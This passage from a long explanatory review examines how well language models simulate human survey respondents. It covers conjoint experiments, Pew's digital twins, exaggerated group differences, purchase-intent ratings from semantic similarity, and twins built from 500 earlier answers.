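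The whole-profile test measures distance as how much one would have to change the simulated set of chosen profiles to turn it into the human set. Profiles that differ in many attributes add more to the distance than profiles that differ in only one. The researchers then compared this distance with those that arose by chance when they shuffled respondents between the two sets.

A pass on this test means little in 12 of the 13 setups, because each distinct profile appeared only one to three times on average and the test could easily miss a real difference. All five models passed at a temperature of 0.5 in one of the two candidate studies, where almost every profile was unique. Every model failed in the climate agreement study, which has by far the most data, with 34,000 observations of about 2,800 profiles.

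At a temperature of 0.5, Llama 3.2, the smallest model, was the only one to pass the whole-profile test in all six versions of the other candidate study, yet it was the worst at predicting individuals. This may be because its answers were noisier, which would bring its overall spread of choices closer to people's while making each choice less accurate. But it failed most of the same tests at temperatures of both 0 and 1, so its passes may also have been partly due to luck.

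The researchers scored the models' predictions of individual choices with F1, which is close to the share of correct predictions when the two options are about equally popular. No model reached 0.7 at any temperature in the five studies where they could run this test. They could not run it on the housing study because its public data lack the necessary details.

That failure was to be expected. In the life-story survey, even a respondent who always knew the majority's true preference would have matched a given person only 71% of the time. If political choices divide people about as much, a score of 0.7 is near the limit for any predictor that doesn't know the person's own tastes. Noise alone would not prevent a pass, since Clayton and colleagues estimate that about 87% of people's answers reflect their real preference. A few demographic facts may reveal too little about what someone wants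 in a candidate or an immigrant.

### Right signs and wrong sizes

Of the tests that compare effects, the sign test is the most favourable to the models. They usually reached or came close to the pass mark of 70% for identifying which levels attract respondents and which put them off. They reproduced the wider pattern of effects less reliably. In the American version of the climate migration study and in one of the studies of candidates, the correlation between simulated and human AMCEs was sometimes too weak to distinguish from zero. People did much better on a comparable test. When Clayton and colleagues repeated all eight of their studies, the median correlation between the new human AMCEs and the published ones was 0.9.

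The models often missed the pass mark for errors in effect size, even though it is lenient. Hung and colleagues justify it with a review of 15 highly cited choice experiments, which found a median AMCE of 0.05. An error of 0.05 is therefore as large as a typical effect. If every effect in a study were that size, a forecast that no attribute mattered would only just fail.

Noise in people's answers could explain part of the error where simulated effects are too large, but probably not most of it. At the average noise level, a simulation that matched human tastes but had no noise would overstate a 5-point effect by less than 2 points. The overstatement would reach 5 points only for effects of about 14 points or more.

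Even with a new human sample of the same size, only about 83% of estimates would fall inside the original confidence intervals, because both samples contain error. A coverage pass mark of 70% allows for this. But the intervals narrow as the human sample grows, so a simulation with the same error can pass against a small study and fail against a large one.

In the climate agreement and immigration studies, the models did exceptionally well on the signs and pattern of effects. The effect sizes in the climate study, however, were far from the human ones. The large sample there may explain the poor coverage, but not the size error, which does not depend on the width of the intervals. A researcher could have used the simulated answers from the climate study to learn which features make an agreement more popular, but it would have been risky to use them to judge whether a popular feature would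 make up for an unpopular one.

The size error was smaller in the immigration study than in the other studies and varied less between models and temperatures, though it exceeded 0.05 in every run. The original paper's title, *The Hidden American Immigration Consensus*, suggests one reason. If Americans of different backgrounds mostly agree about whom to admit, a model has to reproduce only one set of preferences.

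In other kinds of experiment, models have also got the direction of effects right but their size wrong. A team led by Ashwini Ashokkumar asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments with almost 120,000 participants. The economist Bickley points out in a commentary that GPT-4 often ranked the treatments well but estimated effects about twice as large as the real ones. In *AI as Respondent*, Peng, Aassve and Cavalli gave models including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 descriptions of families that about 11,000 people in China and the United States had rated. The models broadly reproduced the direction and rank order of the human effects, giving higher ratings to families that communicate better or earn more.

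### Effects within groups

Hung and colleagues also estimated effects separately for groups such as Democrats and Republicans, or homeowners and renters. Simulated and human effects agreed less within these groups than in the whole sample. The share of effects with matching signs often stayed near the pass mark, but the effect sizes were further off, and the results varied widely from group to group. In the housing study, the median correlation between simulated and human effects was below zero within some types of subgroup.

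Part of this weakness comes from the human data. Splitting a sample leaves fewer people in each group, so the human estimates are less certain, and even a perfect simulation would correlate less well with them. The housing result is especially doubtful because the public data do not record which profiles each respondent saw together. The researchers asked the original author for this information but received no reply. In the other studies, they skipped groupings that depended on attitudes the prompts left out.

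### Changing the model and changing the temperature

A researcher who simulates a survey has to choose a model and a temperature, and usually has no human data to guide the choice. The stability ratio measures how much that choice matters:

stability ratio = spread of estimates between settings ÷ typical standard error of one estimate

The spread here is the variation beyond what sampling error alone would produce. Suppose five models estimate the same AMCE at 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 points, each with a standard error of 1.5. The variance of the five estimates is 22.5, of which sampling error explains 1.5² = 2.25. The spread is the square root of the remaining 20.25, or 4.5, and dividing it by the standard error gives a ratio of 4.5 ÷ 1.5 = 3. If one model gives 7, 8 and 9 points at three temperatures, with the same standard error, sampling error can explain all the variation and the ratio is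 0.

In all six studies, changing the model gave many estimates a ratio above 1, some far above it. Changing only the temperature usually had a much smaller effect. In the candidate study with six versions, the median ratio for temperature was close to zero, but the estimates were uncertain enough that some effects could be larger.

This difference makes sense given how temperature works. If a model picks an applicant 95% of the time at a temperature of 1, it will pick the same applicant about 99.7% of the time at 0.5 and always at 0. Lowering the temperature therefore changes few of the recorded choices and never changes which applicant the model prefers. Another model may weigh profession against language differently and prefer the other applicant, much as two OpenAI models valued the same laptop features differently.

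Hung and colleagues had also planned to test a very high temperature, 1.5, but dropped it because some of GPT-4o's replies ran to hundreds of lines, with incoherent reasoning and stray foreign characters. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) notes that OpenAI's newer GPT-5 series of reasoning models does not let users set the temperature.

In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) varied the model, the temperature, how much the prompt revealed about each person, and whether the questions came one at a time or together. Across 252 combinations, those that did well on one measure of fidelity often did poorly on another. Cummins then repeated part of Argyle and colleagues' original work in 66 alternative ways. The correlation between human and simulated patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so a researcher could have judged the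 method anywhere from poor to good without making an obvious mistake.

Hung and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to run their simulated surveys on several models and report how far the results differ. This would expose results that depend on one model, but it would reduce some of the savings that make simulation attractive. It would not show which model is right, since no model in their study was best throughout. Agreement between models would also be weaker evidence than agreement between independent human samples, because models are trained on much of the same text.

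### Recall of published studies

All six studies were public long before the researchers ran their simulations, and the models' training data probably included material about them. A model could therefore reproduce a finding it had memorized without being able to predict how people would choose in a new survey. Hung and colleagues raise this possibility for the immigration study in particular and argue that it strengthens their conclusion. Memorization should pull simulated answers towards the published results, and the answers still fell short, so the scores are best read as an upper bound on how well the models would predict a new survey.

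The argument is convincing for the signs of the effects but less so for their sizes, because a partly memorised finding can also lead a model to overstate an effect. A model trained on text reporting that Americans favour educated immigrants might choose the more educated applicant nearly every time, which would get the sign right but make the effect much too large. The climate agreement study has been public since 2013, and if the models memorised any of it, they did not memorise the numbers well enough to reproduce them.

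Hung and colleagues also did not measure how much the models remembered. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, a 2026 paper about using language models to reanalyse data, describes a simple test that they could have adapted. The model receives the reference to a published paper and one of its claims, without the data, and estimates the size of the effect. A study counts as possibly contaminated if the estimate falls within 0.05 standard deviations of the published figure. A good guess could also fall within that range, so a match does not prove that the model recalled the result.

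The prompts did tell the models to "Use only knowledge that they would have", meaning the simulated person. Evidence from newer models suggests that such instructions do not work reliably. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) paired obscure real products and organisations with invented ones that had similar names, such as psyllium husk and "Psyllyer humb". They had GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 models play people who knew little about the field, and told them they had never heard of the item. In a separate check on two of the models, the simulated people never claimed to know the real items. But the simulated people still rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than the invented counterparts. Some of that gap may come from the invented names, which are hard to match perfectly to real ones. The experiment shows that a model's knowledge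 can affect its answers despite the prompt. Because it concerns facts about products, it does not show that the models in the political study remembered survey results.

The cleanest solution is to run the simulation before the human results become public, as Hung and colleagues recommend for future work. GPT-5.4's success with the life stories, which were unpublished at the time, is evidence that good results do not always require recall.

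### Stronger models

The upper bound applies at most to the five models in the study. Hung and colleagues deliberately left out the most advanced models because of cost and because they suspected that such models would work through each choice logically instead of reacting as people do. They had registered a plan to include Gemini 2.5 Pro but dropped it. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and far more capable models were available by September 2026. The researchers say their evidence concerns affordable research practice and does not establish a limit on what better models could do.

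As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the six studies with a model from that year. Two 2026 papers come closest. *Investigating the Utility of LLM-Based 'Silicon Samples' in Political Science Conjoint Experiments*, presented at a political science conference in April, concludes that prompting without examples is not enough to simulate human choices. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* tested GPT-5.2, Gemma and Llama, but not in a choice experiment. All three models got the directions of the main effects right. GPT-5.2 came closest to people on the sizes of effects and on how they differed between groups, while Gemma's effects were too small and Llama's much too large. This fits the idea that stronger models get sizes right more often, but it is only one comparison, and the models differ in many ways.

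*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), dated 30 November, repeated three foreign-policy experiments, mainly with GPT-4o, which even very recent research often relies on. One experiment described the same response to an epidemic in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. For individuals, GPT-4o matched the human result in all three experiments when results were classed as a positive effect, a negative effect or no clear effect. For small groups that discussed the decision or advised a leader, it got the direction of the effect right in five of six comparisons.

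### Matching the evidence to the claim

Like D'Ecclesiis and colleagues, Hung and colleagues conclude that the evidence a simulation needs depends on its intended use. Rough agreement on the signs of effects may be enough to check whether a planned survey produces plausible patterns. Replacing human answers in an estimate requires accurate effect sizes and accurate measures of uncertainty. Standing in for particular respondents also requires accurate individual choices. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman 2026) similarly distinguishes exploratory research, where better prompts and other informal repairs can be useful, from confirmatory research, which needs formal statistical guarantees.

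Hung and colleagues describe these requirements as a hierarchy. They want their discipline to map where simulation works at each level, so that individual researchers need not run a human survey alongside every simulated one. Their own results make such a map hard to draw, because a model that passed on signs for immigration might fail on the pattern of effects for candidates, and another model might do the reverse. The map would need an entry for each combination of topic, model and level, and companies replace their models every few months.

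They also propose using simulations to find published human results that are worth rechecking. Recall of training data is a particular problem for this use. If a published finding is wrong and the model was trained on it, the simulated respondents may well reproduce the mistake, and the result would look like a successful replication.

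## Opinion polls and purchase-intent surveys

In most surveys, people answer direct questions rather than choose between lists of attributes. In an opinion poll, they might say whether they approve of the president, and in a purchase-intent survey, they might see a new body wash and rate how likely they are to buy it. The result is a share or an average, so the published figure directly reflects errors that would partly cancel out in an estimate of willingness to pay. Pollsters also report many findings by group, which makes errors about groups more serious.

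### Pew's digital twins

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested simulated respondents against its own panel and published the results on 30 September 2026 in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026). Each simulated respondent was a digital twin, a copy of one real panel member. Pew gave a language model the member's demographic profile and earlier answers, then had it complete new questionnaires as that person, with one answer per question (Wang, Shan and Ku, *Necessary for What?*, 2026).

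The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a chapter of the report, also reports that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

Pew's human benchmark is better protected than most against AI-generated answers, and is unlikely to include many. Pew Research Center calculates that someone running five AI accounts could earn $30,000 a month from online surveys that anyone can join, but only $22 a month from its own panel, whose members have one account each and take fewer than two surveys a month. However, Pew is not a neutral party, because its work is surveying people and *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane, 2026) commits it to publishing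 only the views of real people.

### How likely answers become universal ones

A single habit could produce both the exaggerated differences and the near-universal answers. Suppose that 70% of one group and 45% of another support a policy. Anyone who has to guess the answer of one member of the first group, knowing nothing else, should guess "support", and for the second group should guess "oppose". Each guess is sensible, but a poll made of such guesses is badly wrong:

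| | Real support | Support among the best guesses |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 70% | 100% |
| Second group | 45% | 0% |
| Difference | 25 points | 100 points |

Wang and colleagues suggest that taking one answer per respondent, as Pew did, can turn a common attitude into near-unanimity. A model that drew its answers at random in the right proportions would avoid this problem, but many models do not answer that way. GPT-5.4, for instance, nearly always repeated its choice between two life stories, although people were divided between them.

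Language models match the distribution of human answers more closely when they give a probability for every possible answer than when they predict a person's answer. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested both prompts on four models, using questions from two large public surveys. It compared the simulated and human distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, the divergence was between 0.056 and 0.090 for single answers and between 0.011 and 0.023 for probabilities. On the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries, the divergence for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.274 for single answers and 0.037 for probabilities.

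### The demographic baseline

Chen and colleagues also asked whether a language model predicts individuals' answers better than a much simpler method. Their main comparison is with a lookup table. To build it, they sorted half of the real respondents by education, race, sex and political views, and recorded the most common answer to each question for each combination. To predict what a conservative white woman with a high-school education thinks about gun permits, they look up the most common answer among such women in that half of the sample. If a combination has fewer than 20 people, the table uses education and race alone, or if necessary the most common answer overall. For the World Values Survey, it uses country, education and age group.

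The table below shows how often each method predicted a person's exact answer when the models gave a single answer. The people came from the half of the sample that the researchers had not used to build the lookup table.

| Predictor | General Social Survey | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 23.6% |
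| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 17.9% |

No language model beat the lookup table on either survey. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave probabilities and the researchers took its most probable answer, it matched the table's accuracy of 58.9% on the American questions but reached only 27.7% on the World Values Survey. A logistic regression trained on the same demographic facts was right 62.2% of the time on the American questions, more often than the table or any language model.

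The gap between the models and the lookup table on the World Values Survey is smaller than it looks, because many of the questions use a scale from 1 to 10, and predicting 8 for someone who answered 10 counts as a complete miss. Measured by distance, the three larger models were off by 1.83 to 1.86 points on average and the lookup table by 1.74. The models still did worse, but a difference of about 0.1 points would hardly matter to a planner who only needed a rough position on the scale.

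The lookup table also has an advantage over the models because it contains thousands of human answers to the question it predicts. A company usually turns to simulation because it has no such answers. These comparisons are therefore the strongest evidence against using a model to fill gaps in a survey that people have already taken, where the simpler method is available and costs less. They are weaker evidence against using a model to predict answers to a new question.

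### Groups that differ too much

Chen and colleagues measured the exaggeration of group differences with a statistic called eta-squared, the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains:

share explained = variation between group averages ÷ total variation

The share of variation in answers that group membership explains is 0% if all groups have the same average, and 100% if everyone in a group gives the same answer and the groups differ. Among real Americans, political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks, compared with up to 67% in the simulated answers. For attitudes to the roles of men and women, the share is about 10% in the real answers and 60% to 69% in the simulated ones.

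A simulation can overstate the share of variation explained by group membership in two ways: by exaggerating the differences between group averages or by producing answers that vary too little within groups. Suppose two groups of equal size average 1.9 and 2.1 on a three-point scale, and answers within each group have a standard deviation of 0.7. Group membership then explains 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.49) = 2% of the variation. If the averages stay the same but the standard deviation shrinks to 0.3, it explains 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.09) = 10%. A simulation that gets every group average right can therefore still overstate how much demographics explain.

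Narrow answers alone cannot explain a figure like 67%. The simulated group averages were also too far apart. Chen and colleagues calculated the share of each group that answered at the high end of the scale, then compared the groups with the highest and lowest shares. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the typical gap was 2.3 times the human one on the American survey and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. In one case, people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, while the simulated groups differed by 74. The larger model in each family was no better than the smaller one on this measure, and often worse.

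Chance inflates these figures somewhat because each question had only about 100 simulated respondents. Even if their answers had nothing to do with politics, dividing them into seven political groups would appear to explain about 6% of the variation (6 ÷ 98). The typical excess on the American survey was 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt, so the small sample may explain part of it, but the extreme cases are far too large to be explained this way.

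The exaggeration matters when a company or campaign uses a simulation to decide whom to target. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the wrong group as the most extreme in half of the comparisons on the American survey and 72% of those on the World Values Survey. Some of these mistakes would matter little because the real groups barely differed. But in 28% of the World Values Survey comparisons, the model showed a gap of at least 25 points where the human gap was 10 points or less, so a team could build a campaign around a division that is small or absent among real people.

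### Following the label or the person

A digital twin receives a person's demographic profile and earlier answers. Wang and colleagues separated the effects of the two by sometimes pairing a person's answers with someone else's profile. They used American respondents from a 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality and a 2023 international survey on national identity. Each of eleven open models received eight of a person's earlier answers. In one condition, the prompt also included 15 demographic facts about that person, and in another, 15 about a randomly chosen respondent.

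Because the profiles are random, the researchers can group the same simulated answers either by people's real characteristics or by the profile in the prompt. Differences should appear between the real groups if a model relies on the earlier answers, and between the profile groups if it relies on the profile.

Income is the clearest example. Real people with household incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account than those with incomes of $30,000 to $50,000. In the typical model's answers, this gap was 51 points when the researchers grouped the answers by the income stated in the prompt, but 2 points when they grouped them by the real person's income. Across all the group differences that the Pew survey clearly established, the typical model reproduced 36% with answers grouped by the profile in the prompt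 and 12% with answers grouped by the real person.

It is reasonable for a model to predict that somebody with a stated income over $100,000 owns shares, because high earners are likely to own them and the model cannot detect that the profile belongs to somebody else. A statistical model trained on real respondents also followed the wrong profiles, but it made more use of people's own answers and reproduced 27% of the differences that appear when people are grouped by their real characteristics.

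The result undermines a common way of validating simulated respondents, which is to check whether the simulation reproduces known differences between groups, for example that richer people own more shares. A model can pass this check by relying on what is typical of a group, without using the individual's answers. Passing is therefore weak evidence of how well the simulation will perform on questions where group membership predicts answers poorly.

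When given the correct profiles, the typical language model reproduced 76% of the real group differences in people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, but only 22% of those in their attitudes. The statistical model reproduced 92% of the differences in circumstances and 77% of those in attitudes, though it could use other people's answers to each question. In the Pew survey, Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate income in retirement. In the answers simulated by seven of the eleven language models, atheists were more likely to say this.

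The same models also reproduced the overall distribution of opinion poorly. Before they received any profiles, 22% to 51% of their simulated answers, depending on the model and survey, would have had to switch options to match the human distribution, compared with about 2% for the statistical model. Adding people's own profiles improved the typical language model by less than one percentage point. These results don't show whether richer personal data would help more.

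### Why some tests find groups too similar

Pew found that simulations exaggerated differences between groups, as did Chen and colleagues, but Wang and colleagues found that simulations understated them. Even with the correct profiles, the typical simulated difference was about a fifth of its real size. Real white respondents were 20 points more likely than Black respondents to think the federal government should not prioritise reducing economic inequality, but seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other.

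Part of the conflict comes from which differences each study counted. Wang and colleagues included only differences that were statistically clear and at least 5 points among real people, so their main measures would miss a political divide over banks that a model had invented. Chen and colleagues included questions on which real groups barely differ, where even a modest simulated gap is several times the human one. The same model could therefore flatten differences in Wang's study and exaggerate them in Chen's.

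How the researchers collected answers also matters. Wang and colleagues used the probabilities that the model assigned to all the answers, which avoids turning 70% support into 100%. This cannot fully explain the difference in results, because Chen and colleagues still found exaggeration when their models stated probabilities. The studies also used different questions, and Wang and colleagues gave their twins eight earlier answers to draw on, while Chen and colleagues gave their simulated respondents none.

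Verasight's tests also found errors in both directions. Verasight sells access to panels of human respondents, so it benefits commercially when simulations fail. In a 2025 test that Futurism reported, GPT-4o mini exaggerated Black voters' disapproval of Donald Trump by 15 percentage points. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes a later test of a system called THESEUS, which pulled every party group towards an even split. Its errors were 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, compared with 6.6 for the whole sample. Democrats were therefore the worst-simulated party in that test, whereas Pew's summary of its own results singles out Republicans.

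Simulated results can also be accurate overall but wrong for subgroups. According to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, its first test came within 4 percentage points of human polls on frequently asked political questions, but errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. Overall accuracy also depended on the question. THESEUS was within 2.1 points on Trump's approval rating, which pollsters measure constantly, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced its error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

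Election results can be used to test simulated polls without relying on another survey. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated and real polls with the results of 14 races. The typical error in the margin between the two main parties was 8.3 points for simulated polls and 6.4 for averages of real polls taken on the same day. Fourteen races are too few to show which method is generally better, but these results provide no evidence that simulation can replace polling.

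### Turning free text into ratings

Simulations have had more success in ranking new products. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) used 57 surveys of ideas for personal-care products, with a total of 9,300 American participants. In each survey, 150 to 400 people saw one idea and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy the product. The researchers work for PyMC Labs, which develops the method, and Colgate-Palmolive, which makes such products, so they have an interest in the method's success. The surveys were a company's own and the products were hypothetical, so the possibility that the models recalled published results is less of a concern than in the political experiments.

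When asked directly for a number, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both old models by late 2026, mostly answered 3 and almost never 1 or 5, while most people answered 4 or 5. Maier and colleagues therefore let the model answer in words and converted the words into a rating. Their method, semantic similarity rating, has five steps.

1. The model receives a description of one real participant, such as age, gender, income and region, and an image of the product idea.
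2. It answers the question "How likely are you to purchase the product?" in a short text, for instance that it would probably buy the product because it is easy to use.
3. An embedding model converts the text into a long list of numbers, called a vector. Texts with similar meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions.
4. A program compares this vector with those of five reference statements, one for each rating, that run from being unlikely to buy to being likely to buy. The measure is cosine similarity, the product of the two vectors (multiplied number by number and summed) divided by the product of their lengths.
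5. The program turns the five similarities into probabilities. It subtracts the lowest from all five and divides each result by their sum.

The subtraction is necessary because even opposite statements about buying something have similar vectors, so the raw similarities differ very little. With invented numbers, the last step looks like this:

| Rating | Similarity to the reference statement | After subtracting the lowest | Probability |
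|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 30% |

The average rating for this reply is 3.9. The researchers repeated the calculation with six sets of reference statements and averaged the probabilities. They then averaged over all the simulated participants to get the result for a product.

The score for agreement between the simulated and human distributions is 1 minus the largest difference between their cumulative shares at any rating. For GPT-4o, it rose from 0.26 when the model gave numerical ratings directly to 0.88 with similarity rating, which means the largest difference fell from 74 percentage points to 12.

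This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the simulated shoppers differ from one another as real shoppers do. A single reply produces a spread of ratings, so the method can produce a realistic distribution of answers even if every simulated shopper writes the same sentence. If they all wrote the reply in the table, 10% of the answers would still be 2 and 30% would be 5.

### What 90% of test–retest reliability means

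Maier and colleagues report that their method achieves 90% of human test–retest reliability in ranking products. They calculated the average rating of each of the 57 products among people and among simulated shoppers, and the correlation between the two sets of averages was 0.72 for GPT-4o.

Human averages contain sampling error, so a second survey would not reproduce them exactly either. To estimate how well it would, the researchers split the participants in each survey randomly into two halves and correlated the product averages of one half with those of the other. They did this 2,000 times. The score is

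correlation between simulated and human averages ÷ correlation between two human halves

with a random half of the human participants in both parts. A result of 90% with a correlation of about 0.72 implies that the two human halves correlated at roughly 0.8.

A correlation of 0.72 accounts for about half of the variation in the products' average human ratings (0.72² = 0.52). The 90% doesn't mean that the simulation predicted 90% of people's answers or that its ratings were within 10% of theirs. It also wasn't measured by asking the same people twice, as test–retest reliability usually is.

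A score can also exceed 100%, although Maier and colleagues describe the correlation between the halves as a theoretical ceiling. Both halves contain sampling error, whereas a perfect forecast of the whole population's views would contain none. If the halves correlate at 0.8, such a forecast would correlate with either half at √0.8 ≈ 0.89 and score 0.89 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 112%. The simulation reached about 80% of that maximum, which is still a good result for a method that uses no human ratings of the products as training examples.

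The correlation also doesn't measure the size of the differences between products. Real product averages clustered around 4.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.2 points, while GPT-4o's averages had a standard deviation of 0.31. Maier and colleagues see the wider spread as a possible advantage because it separates good ideas from bad ones more clearly. But it would mislead a company that used the simulated ratings to forecast how much better one product would sell than another.

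Similarity rating improved the ranking less than it improved the distribution. When GPT-4o was given the products as text instead of images, asking it for a number reached 90% of the human benchmark, while similarity rating reached 83%. Similarity rating did better in the other three combinations of model and format. The researchers wrote and adjusted the reference statements by hand for these same 57 surveys, so results on a new set of products may be worse.

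### Leaving out the demographics

Maier and colleagues removed the personal descriptions from the prompt to find out how much they contributed. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash with product images. People's average rating was 4.0.

| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Ranking, share of human benchmark | Similarity of distributions | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct number, with demographics | 80% | 0.39 | 3.2 |
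| Similarity rating, with demographics | 91% | 0.80 | 3.5 |
| Similarity rating, without demographics | 16% | 0.91 | 3.9 |

Without demographics, the distribution of answers was closer to the human one than in any other version, but the ranking of products was almost useless. Even the best of the six sets of reference statements reached only 50%. The model rated nearly every product highly, as people did, and that was enough to match the distribution. A buyer of simulated surveys who checked only whether the answers looked realistic would therefore have preferred the version that ranked products worst.

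Maier and colleagues conclude that a model without a detailed persona rates products too positively and makes too little use of the product description. Alternatively, the demographics may have given the model information about each survey's sample. Each product had its own participants, so if one survey happened to include more people with money troubles, both the human and the simulated ratings of that product would be lower. Giving the model randomly reassigned profiles, as Wang and colleagues did, could distinguish between the two explanations.

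The researchers also trained a conventional machine-learning model on half of the surveys, using the participants' demographics and each product's category, price tier and source, and tested it on the other half. It reached 65% of the human benchmark for ranking, compared with 88% for GPT-4o in the same test. GPT-4o's advantage contrasts with the results of Chen and colleagues. The conventional model had no human ratings of the products it was tested on and no access to their descriptions. A language model seems most useful in this situation, where the new information is in the text and nobody has answered the question yet.

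### Good rankings with wrong groups

Both of Maier and colleagues' models reached about 90% of the human benchmark for ranking, but only GPT-4o fully reproduced the differences by age. Middle-aged people gave higher ratings than younger or older people, and Gemini 2.0 Flash missed the drop among older people. Both models reproduced the lower ratings of people with money troubles, though GPT-4o exaggerated the effect of one description of financial difficulty. Neither consistently reproduced differences by gender, region or ethnicity. As with the laptop shoppers, a model that reproduced the effect of one characteristic did not necessarily reproduce the effect of another.

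Errors like these don't necessarily change the ranking. Suppose two age groups of equal size agree in their ratings of three products, but the simulated ratings are half a point too high for younger people and half a point too low for older people.

| Product | People, both age groups | Simulated, younger | Simulated, older | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 4.7 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
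| B | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| C | 3.8 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 |

The simulated averages correlate perfectly with the human ones, but the simulation shows a one-point difference between age groups that is absent from the human data. Even if the errors for the two age groups did not cancel out, they would shift the averages for all three products by the same amount and leave their order unchanged, as long as each survey had the same mix of ages. A company could safely use this simulation to decide which product to develop, but it would waste money if it relied on the simulated age difference and advertised only to the young.

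## Simulating particular people from their own data

A few demographic facts leave out most of what distinguishes one person from another. That may be why adding demographics barely helped GPT-5.4 predict choices between life stories, and why no model in the political experiments reached the pass mark for individual choices. An obvious remedy is to give the model far more information about each person, such as hundreds of earlier survey answers, past choices or years of online posts. Investors are funding this idea. Kinzinger and Hartmann note that Simile, a company that simulates people's behaviour, raised $100 million in February 2026.

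### Twins built from 500 answers

The broadest test is *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui, Toubia and colleagues, 2025). Gui and Toubia had also run the supermarket experiments. The study used a public data set called Twin-2K-500, in which about 2,000 Americans answered more than 500 questions over four sessions. Answering them all took 145 minutes on average. The questions covered personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences, common biases and shopping choices, along with 14 demographic facts.

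Between April and June 2025, 1,784 of these people took part in 19 new studies. The researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance, such as how willing someone was to share an article or apply for a job. They then gave GPT-4.1 each participant's earlier answers and had it complete the same new questionnaires as that person. For each outcome they calculated

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the twin's answer and the person's ÷ length of the scale)

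If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one point out of a possible six, so its accuracy is 83%. The researchers also calculated the correlation across participants, which shows whether the people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
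| More than 500 of the person's answers | 74.8% | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 62.9% | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 74.8% corresponds to an average error of about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale. Removing everything about the person increased the error by less than 0.1 points. The difference in accuracy between the full twins and the demographic ones was not statistically significant. The full data did improve the correlation, but only to about 0.20. If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.20 puts two randomly chosen people in the right order 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. (The correlation is above zero even without personal information because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

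The twins' average answer to a question differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. That is about the error of a survey of five people, whose average answer would typically be off by 0.36 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues compare it to a survey of about 10 people, but the average of 10 people's answers would typically be off by only 0.25.

Earlier results had sounded much better. Twin-2K-500 reported a "relative accuracy" of 88%, and a study of twins based on two-hour interviews reported 85%. Relative accuracy is the twin's accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduce their own answers. The twins in Twin-2K-500 had an accuracy of 72%, so people must have reproduced their own answers with an accuracy of about 82%. If the participants in the 19 new studies were equally consistent, a model with no data about them would have a relative accuracy of 90%,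 and random answers would have 77%. A high relative accuracy therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a model that has no personal data.

The interview study also reported a much higher correlation, but it compared each person with their twin across questions. A twin that gave the population's average answer to every question would score well on that measure, because some statements are more popular than others with nearly everyone. Peng and colleagues compared people with one another on the same question, which is the comparison a company needs to find likely buyers.

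The researchers also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned on Twin-2K-500, but the ordinary GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0 gave the best overall results, with a correlation of 0.232 and an accuracy of 75.2%. A summary one tenth as long as the full record worked about as well.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the errors and found five. They had not preregistered hypotheses about these patterns, so the findings are exploratory.

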